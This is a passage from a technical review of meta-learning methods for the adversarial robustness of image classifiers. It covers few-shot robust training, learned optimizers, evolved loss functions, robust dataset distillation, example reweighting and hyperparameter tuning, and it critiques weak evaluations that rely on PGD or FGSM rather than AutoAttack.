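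The best purely episodic method and the best ordinary one are within about a point of each other, which suggests that meta-learning has lost its original advantage. A more controlled comparison in the 2024 paper supports this. Dong and colleagues trained the same networks with closely matched losses, once episodically and once as ordinary classifiers over all the training classes. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, episodic training was about 2.5 points better on clean images but 3 to 4 points worse under attack. With ResNet-18, it had 68.6% clean accuracy and 45.7% under AutoAttack, against 66.2% and 48.8% for ordinary training. With the larger ResNet-34, the figures were 72.4% and 49.9% against 69.9% and 53.6%.

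Meta-learning still seems useful as one part of a method. RESISTANCE trains two copies of a network side by side, one episodically and the other as an ordinary classifier. After every update it blends their weights into a third network, and every ten updates it copies the blend back into both. Attacks on the two copies start from a shared perturbation for each class, and the less robust copy gets a relatively higher learning rate. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.3% with two episodic copies, 51.2% with two ordinary copies, and 58.8% with one of each. The mixed pair also had the highest clean accuracy. All three setups used two networks, so the gain is not just a result of having a second one.

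Dong and colleagues attribute this to different weaknesses. In their plots, episodic training splits a class into several clusters, some of which overlap with other classes, whereas ordinary training keeps the classes further apart. This explanation fits how the ranking changes with the perturbation limit. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, *Defensive Few-shot Learning* is 0.8 points ahead of the 2022 method at a limit of 4/255 but 2.2 points behind at 12/255.

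RESISTANCE also does well when trained with a faster attack, a version of FGSM that first adds random noise. This attack cut its training time from 16.9 to 5.3 hours and left its accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged, at 50.4% instead of 50.5%. One-step attacks can therefore work in training, even though ADML had trouble with FGSM.

The early meta-learning methods transfer less well to a different dataset. When the methods were trained on Mini-ImageNet and tested on 5-shot tasks from CIFAR-FS, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.0% for querying, 42.0% for the 2022 method and 50.3% for RESISTANCE. When they were trained on CIFAR-FS and tested on Mini-ImageNet, it was 14.2%, 30.2% and 35.0%. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on many small tasks makes a model overfit to the classes in those tasks. This is a serious weakness because meta-learning is meant to prepare a model for unfamiliar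 tasks.

### Cheaper training and pretrained models

Some methods train without adversarial examples. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples*, argued that attacks mostly disturb an image's fine detail, or high frequencies. They trained a network on increasingly blurred images to match the outputs of a second network that saw the originals. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS, they reported robust accuracy 28.2 points higher than R2-D2 with adversarial querying, in about a fifth of the training time.

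The final prediction averages the network's outputs over several blurred copies of the image. To test a gain of that size properly, a white-box attack has to differentiate through the blurring and the averaging, because otherwise it targets a different system. The method also fine-tunes on the unlabelled query images before classifying them, an advantage that adversarial querying does not have.

*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) presents a few-shot network that compares classes by the distance between probability distributions, and reports that it resists perturbations of up to 0.30. If that limit applies to each pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, it is more than nine times the standard 8/255. The claim would need to be confirmed with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, especially since the best method in the table above already loses a quarter of its clean accuracy at 8/255.

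Other recent work uses large pretrained models to compensate for having few examples. A vision-language model, which learns from images and their captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. Researchers keep most of the model fixed and train a prompt, here a small set of added input vectors, on a few attacked images per class. Pretraining replaces the meta-training used in adversarial querying. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) trained on 16 images from each ImageNet class, or 1.25% of the training set, and tested on other datasets. Average clean accuracy was 48.2% and average robust accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 42.0% and 13.0% for an earlier prompt method given the same data.

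*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) improved on this approach, raising both clean and robust accuracy by more than 4 points on classes the prompt had not trained on. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) trains two prompts and penalises overlap between them, to discourage the model from relying on shortcuts. Its score combining clean and robust accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets, rose from 20.0% with one image per class to 24.8% with four and 30.1% with sixteen. These models choose among all the classes in a dataset, so their scores are not comparable with those on 5-way tasks.

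## Learning the update rule and the loss function

A set of starting weights fits only one network, and its influence fades over a long training run. An update rule or a loss function can train many different networks from scratch, on data sets of ordinary size. Three studies come closest to learning a rule or loss that produces robust models, but none measured accuracy under a strong attack.

### Why the update rule matters

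Most networks are trained with Adam or a close variant. Adam is a hand-designed optimizer that divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's usual size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

In the earlier example with one strong feature and fifty weak ones, Adam makes the model less robust than plain gradient descent does. The first gradient has a size of 0.5 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in that ratio, but Adam's first step changes all 51 by the same amount, which gives the weak features more influence.

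A better rule would ignore any gradient smaller than 0.15. A feature's gradient is half its mean, and the feature helps under attack only if its mean is above 0.3, the amount by which the attacker can shift it.

| Update rule, one step on clean data | Clean margin | Attacked margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size 2 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Adam's first step, scaled to the same clean margin | 3.0 | −1.2 |
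| Gradient descent, ignoring gradients below 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The last rule gives the same robust model as the 51 separate step sizes but doesn't require advance knowledge of which features are weak, so it would still work on a new task with different weak features. An outer loop that scored update rules under attack could in principle find it. This is harder in real networks, because a fragile feature usually depends on many weights in several layers, and the size of any one gradient is a poor indicator of the feature's fragility.

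### An optimizer scored on noisy images

Metz and colleagues replaced Adam with a small neural network that computes the change to each weight separately. Its inputs include the weight's gradient, averages of that gradient over five timescales, the weight's current value and the number of training steps so far. One hidden layer of 32 units turns these into two outputs, *a* and *b*, which give a step of

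$$\Delta w = 0.001\, a\, e^{0.001\, b}$$

Here *a* sets the direction and *b* adjusts the length. Because the network receives the weight's value and the step number, it can learn its own form of weight decay (shrinking the weights during training) and its own learning-rate schedule.

This optimizer trained a four-layer convolutional network on clean CIFAR-10 images. The outer loop then added Gaussian noise of 0.05 (on a 0-to-1 pixel scale) to validation images, measured the network's loss on them, and used evolution strategies to improve the optimizer. Meta-training ran on 256 machines. It did not converge for every random seed, so Metz and colleagues kept the best of three runs.

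At a noise level of 0.05, networks trained on clean images with the learned optimizer had a lower test loss than networks trained with Adam on images with the same noise. Above about 0.08, Adam with noisy training images did better. The learned optimizer did better again when it also used noisy training images, although meta-training had used only clean ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Adam. Metz and colleagues tuned its learning rate but gave it no schedule or regularisation, both of which the learned optimizer could learn. The Gaussian experiment also did not include a learned optimizer scored on clean images, so some of the gain may come from having a more flexible optimizer rather than from the images used to score it.

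Metz and colleagues included that control in their second experiment. The outer loop scored one optimizer on seven kinds of corruption, including several types of noise and blur, and scored the control on clean images. They held back two other corruptions, frosted-glass blur and fog, for testing, and reported results for these and for two of the seven used in meta-training, shot noise and brightness. With clean training images, the optimizer scored on corruptions did best on frosted-glass blur and shot noise, but the control did best on fog and brightness. Training directly on corrupted images helped much more, whichever optimizer they used.

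All of these corruptions are random, not adversarial. Noise of 0.05 has a much smaller effect than an attack, even though it exceeds the usual attack limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. For a linear model with equal weights and a CIFAR-10 image as input, this noise typically moves the output by about 2.8 times the size of a weight, while the attack calculated earlier moves it by 96 times.

Scoring on noise can even favour the model that is less robust to attack. In the example with 51 features, suppose each feature receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a typical input, the model that uses every feature has a margin of 3.0, and the noise in that margin has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The model that uses only the strong feature has a margin of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Fooling the first model would take noise of nearly six standard deviations, while fooling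 the second would take only a little over three. An outer loop scored on noise would therefore keep the weak features, while one scored under attack would remove them. Metz and colleagues cite earlier research that found a direct link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks, but this example shows that the link does not always hold.

### An optimizer trained on adversarial examples

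In *Learning to Learn from Mistakes*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) used real attacks to train an optimizer. They wanted it to then train new models robustly on clean data, without generating more adversarial examples. If this worked, it would give the benefit of adversarial training without running PGD on every batch.

Their optimizer is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, and has two layers with a hidden state of 20 values. It shares its parameters across all the weights it updates but keeps a separate memory for each weight. To cope with gradients of very different sizes, it receives the logarithm of each gradient's size and its sign as separate inputs. During meta-training, the model being trained minimises a mixture of clean and attacked loss:

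$$\tilde{L} = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x', y)$$

where *x*′ is the attacked version of *x*. Serban and colleagues used the first-order approximation, which still leaves a usable signal here because the LSTM's parameters affect every update directly.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained by the optimizer | One hidden layer of 20 units | Three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 32 units |
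| Training steps | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attacks | FGSM and PGD | FGSM and 7-step PGD |

The MNIST experiments tested perturbation limits of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The optimizer was meta-trained on half of the training data, and the other half was used to test it on a new model. For CIFAR-10, the convolutional and fully connected layers each had their own set of optimizer parameters.

Serban and colleagues plot the new model's loss on attacked images during training. With FGSM, their optimizer's loss is similar to Adam's and sometimes lower. With PGD, the gap between the two optimizers on MNIST is smaller, and they describe the improvements on CIFAR-10 as small.

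Serban and colleagues do not state whether they ran Adam on clean or attacked images, so these curves are hard to interpret. If they used clean images, similar curves suggest that the learned optimizer added little robustness, because clean training provides almost none. If they used attacked images, similar curves would be impressive, because the learned optimizer would have matched adversarial training without using adversarial examples.

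The paper is also unclear about which data the learned optimizer used to train new models. Serban and colleagues write that it used normal data, but they set α to 0 for this stage, which in their formula means attacked images only. In a figure caption, they describe the same stage as using both kinds of data. The value of α may apply only to the plotted loss. If it applies to training, the experiment does not test the paper's main claim.

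The paper also tested an optimizer meta-trained only on clean images, which performed noticeably worse than the one meta-trained on attacks. However, the paper describes using it to train models on attacked images, which it had not encountered before. Its failure shows that a learned optimizer can perform poorly on unfamiliar gradients. Showing that meta-training on attacks makes clean training more robust would require using both optimizers to train new models on the same clean data.

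Even if the question about the training data were settled, loss curves would be weak evidence, and Serban and colleagues report no robust accuracy. On MNIST, 100 steps with batches of 128 cover 12,800 images, less than half of the 30,000 available, so a lower curve may only mean faster learning. Their version of PGD also looks crude, because each step in their formula is as large as the whole perturbation limit. Apart from clipping to the valid range, an attack that starts from the clean image can therefore leave each pixel only at its original value or at the edge of the limit.

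Serban and colleagues also tested only a narrow form of transfer. Their new models share the architecture and starting weights of those used in meta-training, and learn from the other half of the same data set. They acknowledge that learned optimizers do not carry over to different activation functions or noticeably different architectures.

If the new models did train on clean images, a further weakness of the design is that the optimizer learned to handle gradients from a mixture of clean and attacked images but then received gradients only from clean images. A similar mismatch hurt MAML on Omniglot. Adversarial querying avoids the problem, but nobody seems to have tried it with a learned optimizer.

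### Evolving a loss function

The outer loop can also change the loss instead of the optimizer. In *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) trained parametric loss functions to improve the performance of models that learn from them. Their method can use extra information that is available only during meta-training. An attack could provide that information, although their experiments were in ordinary supervised and reinforcement learning.

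TaylorGLO, which Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020) introduced in *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multi-variate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, represents the loss as a polynomial. Their earlier method, GLO, evolved formulas as trees of mathematical operations, but a small change to a tree could make the loss unusable. Small changes to the polynomial's coefficients change the loss only slightly.

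For each class *k*, let *t*_*k* be the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let *p*_*k* be the probability that the model predicts. With *u* = *t*_*k* − φ₀ and *v* = *p*_*k* − φ₁, the loss over *n* classes is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\phi_2 v + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi_3 v^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\phi_4 v^3 + \phi_5 uv + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi_6 uv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi_7 u^2 v\Big]$$

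A full third-order polynomial in two variables has twelve parameters, but four of them belong to terms that do not depend on the prediction and so do not affect training. This leaves eight meta-parameters, φ₀ to φ₇. For example, setting φ₃ to −2, φ₅ to 2 and the rest to zero gives the mean squared error apart from a constant.

The search uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which combinations of parameters to vary together. In each generation on CIFAR-10, it samples 20 candidate losses, partially trains a network with each one, and measures validation accuracy. It then moves and reshapes the distribution it samples the next candidates from. Partial training saves time and favours losses that train networks quickly.

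The evolved loss's benefit to clean accuracy depends on the network. It raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of AllCNN-C, a convolutional network, from 89.7% with cross-entropy to 92.7%. With the larger Wide ResNet 28-5, the two losses gave nearly the same accuracy, 95.5% and 95.6%.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2021), in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning*, tested the same two networks under FGSM. Networks trained with a loss evolved for clean accuracy were more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy at every attack strength. When they repeated the search with accuracy under FGSM as the score, the new losses gave even higher accuracy. They report these results only in a bar chart.

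To explain the gains, they show that the evolved losses discourage overconfidence. Cross-entropy always rewards the model for giving the correct class a higher probability. The loss evolved for AllCNN-C pulls the model strongly towards the correct label on examples it has barely learned, but pushes it away from that label on examples it already classifies with high confidence.

They also examined how sensitive the trained AllCNN-C networks were to changes in their weights. Starting from each network's final weights, they moved along one random direction and plotted the accuracy. With the loss evolved under FGSM, accuracy stayed high over a wider range than with the standard evolved loss. They interpret this as a flatter minimum and a sign of greater robustness.

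This is only indirect evidence, because an attacker changes the pixels and not the weights. A random direction, like random noise, is also a weak test because it rarely comes close to the worst case, and one direction is a small sample in a network with very many weights.

### Why FGSM is not enough

An evolved loss can score well under FGSM by making the attack less effective. Label smoothing is one way to do this. It replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others has a target of 0.01. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen prove that their polynomial can reproduce any amount of label smoothing without changing the labels. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2024 thesis, finds that learned losses for classification often incorporate label smoothing.

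*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) explains why label smoothing helps against FGSM. In a linear approximation, the attacker needs a larger perturbation when the gradients of the correct class's score and a competing class's score are closer together, and label smoothing brings them closer. But gradients that are close at the original image may be further apart elsewhere within the perturbation limit. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested models trained with label smoothing using larger step sizes, restarts and different starting points for the attacks, and concluded that label smoothing does not bring real or stable robustness.

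An attack can fail more directly if it uses the wrong loss. Suppose a model trained with the targets above gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. The smoothed loss is lowest at 0.91, so it increases as the probability rises from 0.95 towards 1. An attacker who follows the gradient of this loss will therefore make the model more confident in the right answer. Using ordinary cross-entropy with the original label avoids this problem. The evolved losses penalise high confidence in much the same way as the smoothed loss, and Gonzalez and Miikkulainen do not specify which loss their FGSM attack uses.

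Other experiments show how misleading FGSM results can be. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately combined label smoothing with FGSM training from larger random starting points, and the resulting model's apparent robustness came largely from gradient masking. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested wide residual networks trained against FGSM on CIFAR-10. At a limit of 4/255, such a network had 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, although its clean accuracy was still 84.9%.

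Those networks trained on FGSM examples, whereas TaylorGLO uses FGSM only to score networks trained on clean images. But a search that compares whole candidates can still find a loss that masks gradients. Real robustness usually reduces accuracy on clean images, as it does in PGD training. It is therefore also a warning sign that the AllCNN-C network trained with the loss evolved under FGSM was as accurate on clean images as the one trained with the standard evolved loss.

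A better experiment could use a 20-step PGD attack with little extra computation, because TaylorGLO attacks only the validation images, after each candidate's partial training. CMA-ES doesn't need the score's gradient, so it could also optimise robust accuracy directly, or even accuracy under AutoAttack, without using cross-entropy as a proxy.

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GLO as its example of evolving a loss function and describes the resulting losses as more robust to adversarial inputs, but the FGSM results support only a much narrower claim.

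### Learned optimizers in 2025 and 2026

Learned optimizers have improved a great deal since these studies, mainly because meta-training now takes much less compute. VeLO, a general-purpose optimizer from 2022, took about 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip). *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO still failed on tasks with more than 600 million parameters. *Celo* (2025) simplified the design, cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, and found that improving an optimizer's architecture and training can help more than making it larger. Celo2 cut meta-training to 4.5 GPU-hours.

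Celo2 normalises the size of each update and leaves the user to tune the overall step size. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained it on four image-classification tasks, using images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The optimiser then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters without becoming unstable, and outperformed a well-tuned AdamW, the commonly used version of Adam.

Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 by restarting some training runs from late, difficult stages and by having the optimizer imitate a hand-designed one early in meta-training. Their version trained a vision transformer to 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. On the 1.3-billion-parameter language model, it did better than Celo2 but worse than Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. They also found that learned optimizers needed stronger data augmentation than AdamW to avoid overfitting on images,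 so the choice of optimizer affects how a model generalises as well as how fast it learns.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) presents an even smaller optimizer, with about 37,000 parameters, that took 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train. Across 12 new tasks, it improved on Adam's default settings by an average of 5.3%, compared with 3.7% for gradient descent with momentum tuned for each task. For the language models in this comparison, Adam still trained the input embeddings and output layer. On a vision transformer, a tuned AdamW was more accurate than the learned optimizer (33.5% against 31.2%).

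None of these optimizers includes an attack in its meta-loss. Xiong and Hsieh, and later Yang and colleagues, used learned optimizers with strong attacks, but to generate the perturbations rather than to train the model on clean data. No published optimizer appears to have been meta-trained against strong attacks and then shown to produce models that withstand AutoAttack. The closest attempt is the 7-step PGD experiment by Serban and colleagues.

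Compute no longer explains the gap. A 20-step attack at every inner step would multiply the number of gradients by 21. If time grows in proportion, Celo2's meta-training would rise from 4.5 GPU-hours to about 95, or around four days on one GPU. Choi and colleagues already use a meta-loss that measures performance on held-out data, so a robust version would only need to attack those examples.

It is less certain whether the result would transfer to larger models. An 8-by-8 colour image has 192 values, while the ImageNet pictures in Huang and colleagues' tests have 150,528. For a linear model with weights of the same average size, the same perturbation limit lets an attacker move the output 784 times as far on the larger image. An update rule that produces robust models for tiny images might therefore produce vulnerable models for larger ones.

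The form of the optimizer also matters. Choi and colleagues divide the weights into groups of up to 256, and every weight in a group uses the same mixture of past gradients. In the one-step example, this would mean a single step size for all 51 features, and with a single step size, the best an outer loop could do under attack was to learn nothing. The optimizer of Metz and colleagues computes each weight's update separately, so it can more easily suppress small gradients while keeping large ones. Celo2 starts the same way, but then orthogonalises the update for each weight matrix as a whole. This amplifies rare directions in the update, which could undo some of the suppression.

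## Learning the training data, example weights and hyperparameters

The outer loop can also change the training images, the weight each image gets, or settings such as the strength of weight decay, while leaving the optimizer and the loss alone. Anyone could then train a robust model with standard software. Models trained on datasets optimized for full-strength attacks have looked very robust under PGD but failed almost completely under AutoAttack. Learned example weights bring small gains that hold up better, and plain hyperparameter tuning seems to bring gains of a similar size.

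### Optimising the training set

*Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) treats the training set as the meta-parameters φ. Its algorithm, adv-KIP, searches for images and labels such that a model fitted to them, without any adversarial examples, resists attacks on ordinary test images.

To avoid unrolling thousands of training steps, Tsilivis and colleagues replaced the network with kernel regression, which has an exact solution. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two images are. With training images *X*_*S* and labels *Y*_*S*, the prediction for a new image *x* is

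$$f(x) = K(x, X_S)\,K(X_S, X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S$$

where *K* holds the similarities between every pair of images from the two sets. They chose the neural tangent kernel, which compares two images by how similarly a network's output on each would respond to changes in the weights. In theory, an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps makes the same predictions as regression with this kernel, so a training set that works for the kernel might also work for real networks. The objective is

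$$\min_{X_S, Y_S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X_T, Y_T)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(K(X_T + \delta, X_S)\,K(X_S, X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S,\; Y_T\big) \Big]$$

At each update, adv-KIP draws a batch of real images, attacks them with PGD against the current kernel model, and changes the training images and labels to lower the loss on the attacked batch. The similarity matrix for 40,000 training images has 1.6 billion entries, and the computational demands limited the experiments to kernels of fairly shallow networks.

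On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, a convolutional kernel with 5,000 optimised images reached 96.3% clean accuracy and 76.6% accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, a fully connected kernel with 40,000 images reached 60.1% clean accuracy and 36.3% under PGD. Including the attack in the meta-loss clearly affected robustness, because training sets from the original KIP algorithm, which optimises only clean accuracy, gave almost no robust accuracy.

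Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the optimised CIFAR-10 images and compared them with adversarially trained networks of the same design. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack, with both attacks at 8/255.

| Network | Plain training on optimised data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 72.1 / 67.0 / 0.0 | 58.1 / 31.5 / 26.2 |
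| AlexNet | 68.9 / 49.1 / 0.9 | 44.4 / 24.4 / 19.0 |
| VGG-11 | 74.9 / 53.2 / 0.3 | 69.7 / 24.9 / 24.1 |
| ResNet-20 | 81.5 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 74.0 / 39.2 / 35.4 |

Under PGD, the optimised data seem to give about twice the robustness of adversarial training on three of the four networks, with better clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, they give no robustness, and halving the perturbation limit to 4/255 raises the best result only to 6.2%.

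The cause is gradient masking through overconfidence, as in the earlier example where multiplying the logits by 30 made PGD fail. The small network was 66.3% accurate under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, but 0.0% under the version based on logit ratios and 0.03% under Square Attack. These networks are extremely confident about nearly every test image. As training goes on, the loss and its gradient shrink towards zero on the images they classify correctly and grow on those they misclassify. In adversarial training, the loss falls on both groups.

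Replacing the cross-entropy attack in the outer loop with one based on logit ratios did not fix this, and AutoAttack accuracy stayed at or below 2.1%. Using TRADES as the outer loss raised the maximum only to 3.6%. One possible reason is that the outer loop attacks a kernel model, while the final test attacks a network that may have become overconfident during its long training. The small network's apparent robustness began to rise only after about 250 epochs, once its training loss had reached zero.

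The problem also occurs outside adv-KIP. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust features" version of CIFAR-10 by generating images that an adversarially trained network represents in the same way as the originals. Many researchers took this as evidence that plain training on suitable data can produce a robust model. When Tsilivis and colleagues rebuilt the data set, the small network trained on it was 52.9% accurate under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. No outer loop had optimised those images against PGD, so the problem cannot be explained entirely by an outer loop exploiting a weak attack.

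In *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) obtained a result that did survive AutoAttack, but against a much weaker attacker. They kept a real network in the inner loop and estimated the effect of the training images from a single gradient step. The attacker could change each image by at most 0.25 in L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which is only about 1/255 per value if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. Plain training on their data gave 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.2% for the best earlier data set.

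Wu and colleagues also proved that their objective works on data much like that in the worked example, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Plain training on the original data gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 0.2% robust accuracy, while training on the optimal data set gives a robust classifier. The proof assumes an exact solution to the inner problem, which a single gradient step does not provide.

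### Small robust data sets

Wu and colleagues' experiments used as many images as the original data set. Dataset distillation aims for far fewer, often between 1 and 50 synthetic images per class, so that training is fast. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) still describes adversarial robustness as a relatively underexplored part of this field.

Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, kept the attack out of the outer loop. They first ran adversarial training on the full data set and saved the network's weights along the way. Their method, MAT, then starts a new network from the saved weights θ_*t*, trains it for *N* steps on the synthetic images, and adjusts the images to bring it close to the weights saved *M* epochs later:

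$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{\|\theta^{\text{synthetic}}_{t+N} - \theta_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta_{t+M} - \theta_t\|^2}$$

With ten CIFAR-10 images per class, simply switching from ordinary to adversarial training runs lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255 from 5.6% to 4.8%. Lai and colleagues found that the weights change too abruptly during adversarial training for a few synthetic images to reproduce the changes. When they saved a running average of the weights instead, robust accuracy rose to 11.9%, with 53.0% clean accuracy. This was better than the other distillation methods they tested, but only 1.9 percentage points above the 10% expected from guessing.

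MAT scored 12.2% under AutoAttack and 14.3% under PGD. The baseline in the same test scored higher under AutoAttack (8.2%) than under PGD (6.5%), so these figures need checking.

*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced C²R, a newer method. It focuses on the attacked images that the network comes closest to misclassifying, or misclassifies by the most, and pushes the features of different classes apart. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at three limits. ROME is an earlier robust method, and D⁴M generates images with a diffusion model and has no robustness objective.

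| Method, images per class | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C²R, 1 | 35.0% | 24.1% | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| C²R, 10 | 48.3% | 30.6% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| C²R, 50 | 64.7% | 40.7% | 22.5% | 3.6% |
| ROME, 50 | 60.2% | 38.7% | 19.0% | 3.1% |
| D⁴M, 50 | 69.8% | 43.0% | 21.8% | 3.5% |

C²R beats ROME at every perturbation limit, but D⁴M either beats C²R or comes within a percentage point of it, and has higher clean accuracy. At the standard limit of 8/255, C²R with 50 images per class has 2.6% accuracy under PGD and 0.2% under the CW attack. Mądry and colleagues' network, adversarially trained on the full data set, has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at that limit.

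At 4/255, the smallest data set gives the most robust model. *DD-RobustBench* (2024), a benchmark of distillation methods, found the same pattern, and found that models trained on distilled data were more robust than models trained on the original data. In Tsilivis and colleagues' tests of the original KIP, robustness also fell as the data set grew, with FGSM accuracy at 8/255 dropping from 2.5% with 1,000 images to 0.1% with 10,000. None of these models is robust enough for the difference to be useful.

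*Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) instead penalises sharp curvature of the loss during distillation, which adds little computation. Lai and colleagues point out that the paper's tests used relatively weak attacks.

### Learning how much each example counts

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust to attacks on new images as training continues. One suggested cause is that the network memorises poor examples, such as mislabelled images. Giving each example its own weight could reduce this, and several hand-designed rules set such weights. GAIRAT, for instance, gives more weight to images that PGD can make the network misclassify in fewer steps.

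Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, learned the rule instead with a method called BiLAW. Here φ is the parameters of a small network that turns an image's margins into a weight. The margins are the probability of the correct class minus the probability of each class in turn. If the classifier gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for deer, the margins for those classes are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. They use all the margins because an attack often makes the classifier predict a class other than the second most probable one.

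Each update has three steps. BiLAW first takes a trial step on a batch of attacked training images, using the current weights *w*_*j*. It then measures the trial model's loss on attacked validation images and adjusts φ to lower that loss. Finally, it discards the trial step and repeats it with the new weights. If *g*_*j* is the gradient from training image *j*, β is the step size and *g*_val is the gradient of the attacked validation loss, then

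$$\tilde\theta = \theta - \beta \sum_j w_j\, g_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\tilde\theta)}{\partial w_j} = -\beta\; g_{\text{val}}^\top g_j$$

An image therefore gains weight if training on it improves the model's performance on attacked validation images, and loses weight if it makes that performance worse, as a mislabelled image tends to.

The table gives results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, with 20-step PGD.

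| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 84.7% | 56.8% | 43.4% |
| Learned weights, no weighting network | 86.6% | 52.8% | 42.9% |
| BiLAW | 87.4% | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 83.1% | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| BiLAW with TRADES | 87.1% | 57.4% | 53.6% |

BiLAW is 5.2 points better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but only 3.4 points better under AutoAttack, where it falls slightly behind TRADES. Setting each weight directly from the gradients, without the weighting network, does 5.1 points worse than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. An outer loop that scores weights with PGD can evidently select weights that work only against PGD.

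Combining BiLAW with TRADES gives the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 1.5 points above TRADES alone. But Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gain in clean accuracy is more convincing, at 4.0 points here and 6.3 points on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack accuracy rises by just 0.3 points. Learned weights seem to recover clean accuracy without losing robustness.

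The outer loop can also choose how far to perturb each training image. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Anti-adversaries*, let it choose the direction too. An anti-adversary is an image changed to lower the loss:

$$x' = x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

This makes the image easier to classify, which limits the damage from a wrong label. One version of their method uses meta-learning to set the direction and limit for each image from features such as its loss and margin. Zhou and colleagues argue that this also makes robustness more even across classes, because training can perturb images from a hard or rare class differently from the rest. Only the training limits should vary, because if the outer loop could also change the limit used in the score, it could lower the loss by shrinking that limit to zero.

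### Tuning hyperparameters against an attack

The simplest form of robust meta-learning is ordinary hyperparameter tuning. φ is a handful of settings, the inner loop is a full run of adversarial training, and the score is robust accuracy on validation images. The outer loop can try different values without needing a gradient. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi et al., 2019) found that the success of adversarial training depends on a few such settings, and that no single choice works everywhere.

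Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, measured how much tuning matters by testing 19,208 configurations on three networks, which took about 50,000 GPU-hours. They trained each network first on clean images and then on attacked ones. Allowing the two phases to have different learning rates, momentum and batch sizes reduced the best achievable error under attack by 5% on average, and by up to about 30% for some targets and training set-ups. These reductions are relative, so for a network with 48% robust accuracy, a 5% reduction in error is 2.6 percentage points. The largest improvements came from lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase.

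Searching for adversarial training hyperparameters takes a lot of compute, but Mendes and colleagues found that results from FGSM training, which takes less compute, correlate closely with those from PGD training. Using FGSM runs to guide the search made it up to 2.1 times as efficient. The final hyperparameters still need to be checked with a strong attack, because models trained with FGSM can lose their robustness to stronger attacks.

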